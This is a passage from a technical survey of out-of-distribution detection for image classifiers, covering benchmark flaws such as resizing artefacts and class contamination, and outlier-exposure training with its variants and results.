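The group of OOD data accounted for 34.2% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of classifier and detector accounted for another 21.1%, more than either did alone. Without the near group, on which most detectors struggle, the combination's share rose to 33.4%. These percentages depend on the choice of groups, classifiers and detectors, but they show that a detector's AUROC can depend heavily on how well it suits the classifier.

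Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to what each detector relies on. ReAct, for example, clips unusually high activations in the network. This works well for a standard classifier, but other training methods change the activations, and clipping may then remove useful information or have little effect. Several leading detectors had their highest or nearly highest scores on the standard ResNet-50, which researchers commonly use to develop and test them. GRAM was more stable, averaging only 1.7 points below its score on the standard classifier.

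SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, at 5.15, but its results varied considerably between classifiers. For classifiers with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or on statistics of the features, such as KNN, GRAM and RMDS. Their main experiment used only ResNet-50, but a smaller check with vision transformers supported its main findings.

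## Test sets that measure something else

AUROC measures how well a detector finds new classes only if class is what distinguishes the OOD images from in-distribution ones. Several popular test sets don't meet this condition, because some of their images have resizing artifacts and others show classes from the training data. Even on a test set without these flaws, a detector can score higher by flagging changes that its users would want it to ignore.

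### Traces of resizing

The shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images released by Liang and colleagues contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing step, as *CSI* (Tack and colleagues, 2020) reported. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identified the cause as nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each pixel of the small image from a single pixel of the large one. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels wide to 32 this way keeps one pixel in eight along each row, so neighbouring pixels in the result were eight pixels apart in the original. They often differ sharply, which makes the picture look grainy. Other methods blend nearby pixels and give smoother pictures, like those in CIFAR-10.

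Tack and colleagues showed how much this gives away by building a detector with no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation:

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\mathcal{N}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of pairs of neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 10, 12, 14 and 16 has a total variation of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while a row with 10, 18, 9 and 20 has 64 + 81 + 121 = 266. The OOD score is the absolute difference between an image's total variation and the average for the training images.

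They also made repaired versions of both test sets with a standard resizing function. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. Rotation prediction trains a network to recognise the angle of a rotated image, and CSI trains one to tell images apart, including rotated copies of the same image. Neither uses class labels here.

| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, repaired | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, repaired |
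|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness only | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| MSP | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

On the original files, a score based only on image smoothness outperformed MSP. The artefacts also changed the ranking of real detection methods. Rotation prediction was two points better than MSP on the original ImageNet images but four points worse on the repaired ones.

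The repaired sets contain different photographs, and the ImageNet one also draws on different classes, so some of the change may come from the content of the images. In a better-controlled comparison, Yang and colleagues (2021) changed the test of CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet one step at a time and measured the AUROC of ODIN, the energy-based score EBO, and Yu and Aizawa's detector MCD.

| Test set | ODIN | EBO | MCD |
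|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Validation images, nearest-neighbour | 97.3% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Same images, with blended pixels | 88.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Same images, with familiar classes moved to ID | 88.8% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

Blending the pixels lowered ODIN's score by nine points, even though the photographs were the same. Switching from test to validation images also lowered every score, by as much as 6.6 points for MCD. Yang and colleagues don't explain this drop, but it suggests that the near-perfect results depended partly on other quirks of the original files.

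### Trivial detectors

Ahmed and Courville had already shown in 2019 that a trivial detector could do very well on these tests. Their detector fits three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, separately for each colour channel, and flags images whose values are improbable. It cannot recognise objects. The table gives its average precision. A random detector would score about 50% on this measure with equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

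| OOD images for CIFAR-10 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| LSUN, shrunken | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |

Faulty resizing can't explain the result for cropped Tiny ImageNet, because cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. The pixel values must differ from CIFAR-10's for some other reason. Fixing the resizing therefore removes only one of the clues a detector can use. The smoothness detector, for example, had an AUROC of 85.9% on SVHN, although nobody has found a fault in those files.

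The pixel detector failed on cropped LSUN because most patches have a nearly uniform colour and texture. Ahmed and Courville compare this to the likelihood failure of generative models described earlier. An even simpler measure, the amount of edge in the picture, reached about 87.5% on the same patches.

When Ahmed and Courville held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, the pixel detector's average precision was 11.2%, barely above chance and far below MSP's. Smoothness also performed poorly on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 52.1%. These results support using OOD images from the same source as the ID data.

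### ID classes in the OOD set

A test set is contaminated if some of the images labelled OOD show ID classes. Tiny ImageNet, for example, includes three kinds of cat and at least six breeds of dog, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should call cats and dogs. In 2021, Yang and colleagues looked for such images in the usual test sets. They first relabelled whole classes as ID, then searched the other classes by hand for images that happened to contain an ID object, such as a dog in a bucket.

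| OOD dataset | Images | Reassigned to ID for CIFAR-10 | Reassigned to ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 (12.1%) | 2,502 (25.0%) |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24.3%) |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |

No images from SVHN, Textures or the other CIFAR dataset were reassigned. LSUN is almost clean for CIFAR-10, but about a quarter of it is contaminated for CIFAR-100. This is probably because CIFAR-100 has classes such as bed, chair, table and bridge, and LSUN's scenes include bedrooms, dining rooms and bridges.

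### The ceiling on AUROC

Contamination limits how high the AUROC of a good detector can be. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images labelled OOD really shows ID classes, and a perfect detector scores them like any other ID images. Every truly OOD image outscores every ID image, so the AUROC for that part of the test set is 1. A contaminated image outscores a random ID image only half the time, so the AUROC for that part is ½. The rule for mixed test sets then gives

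$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 + \varepsilon\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and LSUN as the OOD dataset, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2429 and the ceiling is about 87.9%. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD dataset, the ceiling is 87.5% for CIFAR-100 and 94.0% for CIFAR-10.

A detector can exceed the ceiling only by scoring the contaminated images higher than ordinary ID images. ODIN, for example, reached 99.8% on the original Tiny ImageNet files. If 12.1% of those images were contaminated, its AUROC on the contaminated ones must have been at least 98.3%, even if it was perfect on the rest. It was separating Tiny ImageNet's dogs from CIFAR-10's dogs almost without error, when it should have accepted both. A detector that recognises an image's source can therefore score higher on a contaminated test than one that recognises new classes perfectly.

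The effect of contamination on FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. With ID as the positive class, a perfect detector on CIFAR-100 against LSUN would accept 95% of the contaminated images, which gives an FPR95 of 0.95 × 24.3 = 23.1%. With OOD as the positive class, it would have to flag 95% of the images labelled OOD. Only 75.7% of them are truly OOD, so it would also have to flag 79.4% of the contaminated images. Because these score like ID images, it would flag the same share of real ID images, which gives an FPR95 of 79.4%.

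The derivation assumes that contaminated images score like ID images, and the classifier's accuracy gives a rough check. A standard CIFAR-100 classifier in the 2021 paper labelled 76.65% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and 76.10% after the reassigned LSUN images were added. This implies an accuracy of about 74% on the LSUN images alone, which is close to the accuracy on the original test images and supports the assumption. For Tiny ImageNet, the implied accuracy is only about 41%, so the assumption is less plausible.

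Contamination may also help explain why Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier had a lower AUROC on LSUN (70.7%) than on CIFAR-10 (75.4%). If 24.3% of their LSUN images were contaminated and scored like ID images, the AUROC would be 50% on those images and (70.7 − 0.243 × 50) / 0.757 = 77.3% on the rest. Contamination can't explain the low AUROC on SVHN, which contains no CIFAR-100 classes.

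### Cleaner tests for ImageNet

Contamination is harder to avoid with ImageNet's 1,000 ID classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that most images in some popular OOD sets for ImageNet contain ID objects, according to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026). They created NINCO, the hand-checked set in OpenOOD's near group, to replace those sets.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for OOD images inside ImageNet itself. Its validation set has 50,000 images, and some have the wrong label. One picture labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish with no class of its own in ImageNet-1K. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled the whole validation set and left 2,597 images without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked these in three stages:

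1. Two annotators judged each image independently. They had a description from a language model, results from a reverse image search, the original label, and examples of similar ImageNet classes.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and an image received a verdict only if all three agreed.

An image counted as OOD only if the people checking it could name what it showed and saw no ImageNet class anywhere in it. This left 655 images of 522 different things. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

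The next table shows results for EVA02-L, a large image classifier, using the best of 21 detectors for each test set. ID is the positive class for FPR95.

| OOD dataset | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked for contamination | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The set is small, but sampling error is at most about four points either way, far less than the gap to NINCO. The gap doesn't show that NINCO is a bad test, because the people who labelled ImageNet had mislabelled every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k, which makes the set unusually deceptive. The training images went through a similar labelling process and probably contain similar mistakes. A classifier may have learned from them to label Denison barbs as electric rays, and would then accept another one.

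The lowest FPR95 for any combination of model and detector was about 51%. It came from a vision-language model that compared each image with the names of the ImageNet classes and with thousands of names that a language model had generated for similar things. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the 522 things instead, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The model's features can therefore distinguish most of these images from ImageNet's classes, but a real user wouldn't know which names to supply.

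### A trained class labelled OOD

Balachandran describes another kind of contamination, in which the OOD class was part of the training data. The ID classes were types of scanned document, and the OOD class was memos. But the model had trained on memos, and the detector's examples of ID data also included them. The detector measured how far a document was from those examples, so it treated memos as normal, and its AUROC was 32.6%.

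Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and retrained the model. The table compares the results with those of a supervised probe similar to the one Long and colleagues used.

| Method | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| KNN | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Supervised probe | 100% | 98.5% |

In the left column, the probe separates memos perfectly because the model learned to recognise them as a class, but detectors that use only ID data do badly. Balachandran calls this unusual combination a leakage fingerprint. The test for it flags a dataset pair if the probe's AUROC is at least 95% and the best ordinary detector's is below 65%, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

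In a trial with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Both missed leaks involved the cat class in CIFAR-10. Balachandran also ran the test on 24 standard combinations of model and OOD dataset. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 model tested on CIFAR-10, which had no leak but is a hard pair for ordinary detectors. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate. The more reliable check is to remove the suspected class from the detector's reference examples and see whether the AUROC rises. In the trial, this check gave no false alarms in 20 cases.

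OOD images can show ID classes even when the test result is negative. The 24 combinations included CIFAR-10 against STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes. Balachandran counts the negative result on this pair as correct, because no STL-10 images were in the training data. But if nine-tenths of the OOD images show ID classes, a detector that uses only class can reach an AUROC of at most 1 − 0.9/2 = 55%. The best ordinary detectors reached 77% and 80% on the two models, so they were probably detecting differences between the two collections of photographs.

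### Altered ID images

Even after contaminated images are removed, a detector can still use style to tell ID images from OOD ones. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) therefore adds images of ID classes in an unfamiliar style to the ID side of the test. In one of its examples, a system that checks chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 is trained on images from one source. It should also accept chest X-rays from other hospitals, but reject CT scans and X-rays of hands.

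In the digit test, the classifier trains on MNIST. House numbers from SVHN and handwritten digits from USPS count as ID because they show the same ten digits. The OOD images include notMNIST, a set of letters similar in style to MNIST. The table gives the AUROC on notMNIST, with and without the altered digits.

| Detector | MNIST digits only | Altered digits added |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.8% | 32.5% |
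| EBO | 99.7% | 25.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| SEM | 99.5% | 96.7% |

With the altered digits included, EBO went from the best of the four detectors to the worst, and both MSP and EBO usually rated a letter as more normal than a digit. Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried a score based only on style, computed from the means and standard deviations of first-layer features. Without the altered digits, its AUROC was at least 99.79% on each of six OOD datasets. A method can therefore score almost perfectly on the ordinary test without detecting new classes.

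SEM, their own detector, is designed to cancel out style. It estimates how probable an image's final features $x$ are, which reflect both content and style, and subtracts a similar estimate for the style features $x_n$:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

A high value means the image is probably ID. The subtraction makes detection worse when style is a useful clue. With only MNIST digits as ID data, SEM had an AUROC of 77.3% on Textures, compared with 99.3% for MSP.

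The effect also appears on ImageNet. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted copies, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of ImageNet's classes to the ID side of the ImageNet-1K test. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods. A detector's training, including any auxiliary outliers, can also affect how well it accepts altered images as ID.

A lower score on a full-spectrum test does not always indicate a flaw in the detector. A small network trained on MNIST probably misreads many house numbers, so a warning would be useful, as with the rough sketches in Long and colleagues' experiment. A detector is most clearly wrong when it flags altered images that the classifier still labels correctly.

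### The wrong-question argument

All these faults could be fixed, for example with better resizing, cleaner labels or more varied ID images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a deeper problem would remain even with better tests, because a classifier trained only on ID classes can't be expected to identify OOD data, whatever scoring rule is used.

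They argue that MSP reflects uncertainty about the label and Mahalanobis reflects distance from the training images, but neither measures whether an image comes from a different distribution. An ambiguous photograph of a familiar animal can make the classifier uncertain, and a cat-and-dog classifier can confidently label an airplane that has a feature separating cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues support this with three experiments on feature-based detection:

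- They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and tested it with dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis had an AUROC of only 53.7%.
- They trained a linear probe of the same kind on features from four ImageNet classifiers. On the harder OOD datasets, even this probe couldn't separate the two groups fully. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for feature-based detectors.
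- They used the OOD data to choose the most informative directions in the features. This improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so nobody could choose them without knowing which OOD data to expect.

They also argue that larger models, combined scores, ensembles and outlier exposure don't solve the problem, because none of them changes what the detector fundamentally measures.

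One possible defense of the benchmarks is that an indirect measure can still be useful. Doctors check for fever when they suspect an infection, although the two are different, and the usefulness of the check depends on how often it is wrong. For OOD detectors, this varies widely between test sets. Balachandran compared supervised probes with detectors that see only ID data and found a gap of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but 28.7 points on a text test with an unseen newsgroup about Mac hardware. A benchmark with many kinds of OOD data can show where the indirect measure works and where it fails, which a general argument can't do.

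Another reply is that "irreducible" is too strong a word. The probe is linear, so its error isn't a strict limit on every method that uses the same features. The error also depends on the classifier, and training the classifier on finer distinctions can reduce it, as in Long and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds. On SSB-hard, the probe did far better than the best detector tested, so much of the detectors' error there is reducible in principle. Li and colleagues could answer that the probe was trained on OOD examples and a real detector isn't.

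That answer is the strongest part of their case because, as the artificial datasets described earlier suggest, no assumption about OOD data fits every pair of datasets. No detector can therefore work for every kind of OOD data, but one could still work well enough for the kinds a particular system is likely to receive. A high average AUROC is poor evidence that a detector does so if the test images differ from the ID data mainly in smoothness or style.

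## How training on auxiliary outliers works

A classifier trained only on ID images doesn't have to learn what distinguishes them from other images. Outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, also trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a second set of images, called auxiliary outliers. This is meant to lower its confidence on kinds of images that were in neither set as well.

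### The objective

For a classifier that uses MSP, training with OE minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\,p(x'))\big]$$

The left term is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct class $y$ of an ID image. The right term applies to the auxiliary outliers. It is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives each of the $k$ classes a probability of $1/k$:

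$$H(\mathcal{U};\,p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p_c$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks receives an image of a teapot as an auxiliary outlier. The table shows the outlier term, before weighting, for three possible predictions.

| Cat | Dog | Truck | Outlier term |
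|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The confident prediction costs the most. The term never reaches zero, because its minimum is $\log k$, but only its slope matters for training. The slope with respect to the raw output $z_c$ for a class is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \frac{1}{k}$$

For the confident prediction, the slope is 0.65 for cat and −0.32 for each of the other two classes. Training moves against the slope, so it lowers the raw output for cat and raises the other two until all three probabilities are equal. The teapot's OOD score, one minus the top probability, then rises from 0.02 to 0.67.

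Meanwhile, the classification loss still rewards high confidence on real cats, so the network can satisfy both terms only by telling cats from teapots. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives some evidence that this happens in the later layers. It compared the strongest activations in each part of a network, and those layers separated ID from OOD images more clearly after training with OE than after ordinary training.

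The auxiliary outliers need no class labels, and the detector works as before after training. For the generative model PixelCNN++, Hendrycks and colleagues used a different outlier term, a penalty that is zero only when the model assigns an outlier a lower probability than an ID image by at least a set margin. This partly corrected the likelihood failure described earlier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, AUROC rose from 15.8% to 75.8% on SVHN and from 52.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100.

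### The 2018 experiment

For the two CIFAR datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues trained Wide Residual Networks, a common type of image classifier, for 100 passes through the training data. They then fine-tuned copies of these networks by training them with OE for ten more passes. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, which need larger pictures, they took outliers from about 22,000 ImageNet classes and removed the images in ImageNet-1K.

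The value of $\lambda$ was tuned on random noise and on damaged ID images, such as photographs with inverted colours or shuffled parts, without using the test OOD datasets.

The table gives averages over ten runs and all the OOD datasets for each classifier. FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| ID dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MSP with OE | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MSP with OE |
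|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These large gains took little extra computation. Fine-tuning was so short that it often used only about 1% of Tiny Images, and limiting the outliers to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

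Training with outliers from the start worked even better than fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it gave an FPR95 of 6.15%, compared with 9.50% for fine-tuning. It also lowered classification error to 4.26%, from 5.16% for the ordinary network. Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning for their main results, because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

### Gains on different pairs

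Results differ widely between dataset pairs, which the averages do not show. The next table shows AUROC for the two CIFAR classifiers on the real-image OOD datasets.

| OOD dataset | CIFAR-10 as ID: MSP | With OE | CIFAR-100 as ID: MSP | With OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 87.9% | 93.3% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| LSUN | 89.1% | 97.6% | 70.7% | 83.4% |
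| Places365 | 87.8% | 96.2% | 74.2% | 86.5% |
| Textures | 88.4% | 97.7% | 73.8% | 84.8% |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, OE added between 11 and 15.5 points on the four far datasets but only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, where AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. CIFAR-10 was the easiest of these five datasets for the CIFAR-100 classifier to detect before OE and the hardest, by almost eight points, afterwards.

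The gain on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is larger, at 5.4 points, and close to the 6.6 points on SVHN. But under the bell-curve formula given earlier, OE increased the separation between ID and OOD scores by about 0.46 standard deviations for CIFAR-100, less than half the 1.06 for SVHN.

The averages also include three kinds of synthetic image, two of noise and one of computer-drawn blobs. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, average AUROC rose by 22 points on these and by 10 points on the five real datasets. The 10-point gain is therefore more relevant to a user who expects real photographs.

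Training on outliers also helped little with another near pair. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the Places365 classifier on 69 kinds of scene missing from its training data, AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. The Tiny ImageNet classifier was an exception. Its AUROC on photographs from 800 other ImageNet classes rose from 72.8% to 97.9%, but the outliers came from the same larger collection as the test images.

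Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why training on outliers barely improved the detection of CIFAR-10 images by a network trained on CIFAR-100. A plausible reason is that few of the tiny images used as outliers closely resemble a CIFAR-100 class. The network can then do well on nearly all the outliers without learning to tell a wolf, which is one of its classes, from a dog, which isn't.

### Which outliers help

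Since the gains depend on what the network learns from the outliers, the choice of outliers matters. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several kinds.

Artificial outliers did poorly. When the outliers were training images with added noise, the network quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. Images from a GAN, designed to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, worked slightly better. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 88.1% for MSP alone, 89.6% after training with GAN images and 97.2% after further training with real outliers. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%.

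The variety of the outliers mattered as well as their realism. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. Average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on MSP.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) supports this with a theorem. Under its assumptions, training with more semantically diverse outliers lowers an upper bound on the detector's error on new data. Lowering the upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, since the actual error may be far below it, but the result agrees with the CIFAR experiments. The paper also notes that diverse outliers are expensive to collect.

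The outliers do not always have to resemble the OOD test images. The SVHN classifier was trained with only natural images as outliers, yet its AUROC on icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. One reason may be that house numbers are a narrow category, so a network can learn what digits look like and treat everything else as OOD.

However, it can be important for the outliers to resemble the ID data. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by editing the outliers to look more like the training text. If the two sets differ in some superficial way, a network can use that difference to separate them and learn nothing about their content. For example, if all the outliers in an image dataset were grainy, the network could learn to be unsure about grainy images.

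Mukhoti and colleagues tested the value of close outliers more directly. They trained two kinds of CIFAR-100 classifier with outliers from SVHN, CIFAR-10, or a set of near-OOD images they generated. They then tested the classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, which they had not used as a source of outliers. The table shows AUROC.

| Outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 81.84% |
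| SVHN | 80.02% | 82.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11% | 82.98% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.40% | 85.63% |

The order was the same for both networks, with the generated images best and house numbers worst. Close outliers can also help with far-OOD data. The generated images helped most on SVHN, where they raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 80.97% to 87.02%, compared with 82.97% for CIFAR-10 outliers.

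The two generators served different purposes, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the failure of GAN images in 2018. Mukhoti and colleagues wanted images that look like the training data. The results for CIFAR-10 outliers are also closer to the earlier finding for the Wide ResNet, the type of network that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. Its gain was only 1.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for the ResNet-50.

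About a quarter of Tiny ImageNet's images belong to CIFAR-100 classes. Unless Mukhoti and colleagues removed them, some of the gain could come from flagging images that a detector should accept.

Focusing on close outliers also has a drawback. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest OOD images but became slightly worse on noise.

### An extra class for outliers

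A network can also learn to put outliers in a class of their own, instead of spreading its probability evenly over the ID classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than the uniform target, even with the same kind of outliers.

A classifier trained on auxiliary outliers may still fail to recognize outliers that differ from them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since these resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

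In practice, anyone would use far more than two classes of outliers, so this example shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. The example fits the results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, where most of the improvement came from going from 10 outlier classes to 30. But the porcupines and hamsters also show why variety alone may not be enough, because an unfamiliar image can be closer to an ID class than to any outlier, however many outliers there are.

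### Changes to the method

Later methods keep the basic idea of OE but change the images or the target. MixOE, which *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes, blends each outlier with an ID image:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{out}}$$

With $m = 0.7$, for example, the result is 70% cat and 30% teapot. Such blends fill some of the gap between the two sets of images.

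In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) replaced the cross-entropy on outliers in the loss with the sum of the absolute differences between each probability and $1/k$. They also added a term that keeps the network's average confidence on ID images close to its accuracy on the training data. With the same collection of outliers, average AUROC for the CIFAR-100 classifier rose from 87.9% to 91.8%, but it was still only 78.7% when the OOD test set was CIFAR-10.

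Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, question the uniform target itself. If a classifier knows trucks, cats and dogs, a school bus really is more like a truck than a cat. A uniform target tells the network to ignore this, and Wan and colleagues argue that losing such relationships makes ID and OOD images harder to separate. They therefore use a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target, dividing the raw outputs by a number $T$ greater than one before applying the softmax:

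$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0, the ordinary probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. With $T = 4$, they become 54%, 26% and 20%. The prediction is much less confident, but the order of the classes stays the same. As $T$ grows, the target approaches equal probabilities for all classes. The method learns $T$ during training, balancing closeness to uniform probabilities against closeness to the network's current prediction.

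Compared with OE, this lowered FPR95 by about 2.5 points on both the near and far groups for CIFAR-10 and by about 2 points on both groups for ImageNet-200. For CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 by 9.1 points on the far group but only 0.6 points on the near group. Neither changing the loss nor softening the target has therefore helped much on the near group for CIFAR-100, where OE was weakest. *BootOOD* (2025) suggests a reason, which is that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions in a near-OOD test, and no change of target would fix that mismatch.

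### Larger datasets

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested OE first on CIFAR-10 and then on larger images. On CIFAR-10, training with 300,000 random images as outliers raised the average AUROC for MSP over six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%.

The larger tests used ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet-1K and for collections of birds, cars and aircraft. The tests grouped the new classes as easy or hard by how much they resembled the training classes. The outliers were either scenes from Places or photographs from YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs. The OOD score was the negative of the largest raw output. The table shows AUROC, averaged over five runs.

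| Test | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.28% | 82.42% | 79.37% |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.05% | 75.58% | 72.55% |
| New birds, hard | 79.33% | 73.83% | 70.28% |
| New cars, hard | 82.24% | 78.69% | 71.34% |
| New aircraft, hard | 82.55% | 79.19% | 66.63% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 67.92% | 61.77% | 64.12% |
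| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 86.71% | 80.53% | 82.01% |

Over all ten tests, including the easy groups for birds, cars and aircraft, the published averages are 82.7% for ordinary training, 78.9% for OE with Places and 71.5% for OE with YFCC15M. The ten individual scores for YFCC15M average 74.0%, not 71.5%, but the order is the same with either figure. OE made detection worse overall, and the larger set of outliers lowered the average more than the smaller one.

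The averages understate OE's performance in one respect. A lower AUROC on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R means the detector accepts more of the altered images of ImageNet's own classes, which Zhang and colleagues would count as an improvement. On new ImageNet classes, OE with Places was slightly better than ordinary training. The clearest losses were on birds, cars and aircraft, where training on photographs of scenes is unlikely to help a network distinguish similar species or models.

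The paper attributes the contrast with CIFAR-10 to the outliers, which resembled the test images less in the larger experiments. It found that YFCC15M also worked less well than the 300,000 random images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the size of the ID dataset can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that a general collection of 15 million photographs must contain many birds, cars and airplanes. Training on these as outliers would make the network unsure about its own classes.

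The results are closer to those of 2018 than they first seem, because in both papers OE helped much less with fine distinctions than with obvious ones. In 2018, OE also raised average AUROC on the large Places365 dataset by 24 points, but mostly on noise, icons, house numbers and other images unlike scenes. On new kinds of scene, it raised AUROC by less than two points.

With 80 Million Tiny Images no longer available, OpenOOD v1.5 supplies TIN-597 as auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-800 for ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues list none for ImageNet-1K.

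### The cost in accuracy

OE trains one network to be confident about ID images and unsure about outliers, so the network may become unsure about ID images too. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to keep this effect small, and fine-tuning raised the error on CIFAR-10 by only 0.11 percentage points. Accuracy fell more in other experiments. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, it fell from 95.5% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10. Papadopoulos and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.7% to 73.1% with their full method, and to 71.3% without the term that controls confidence.

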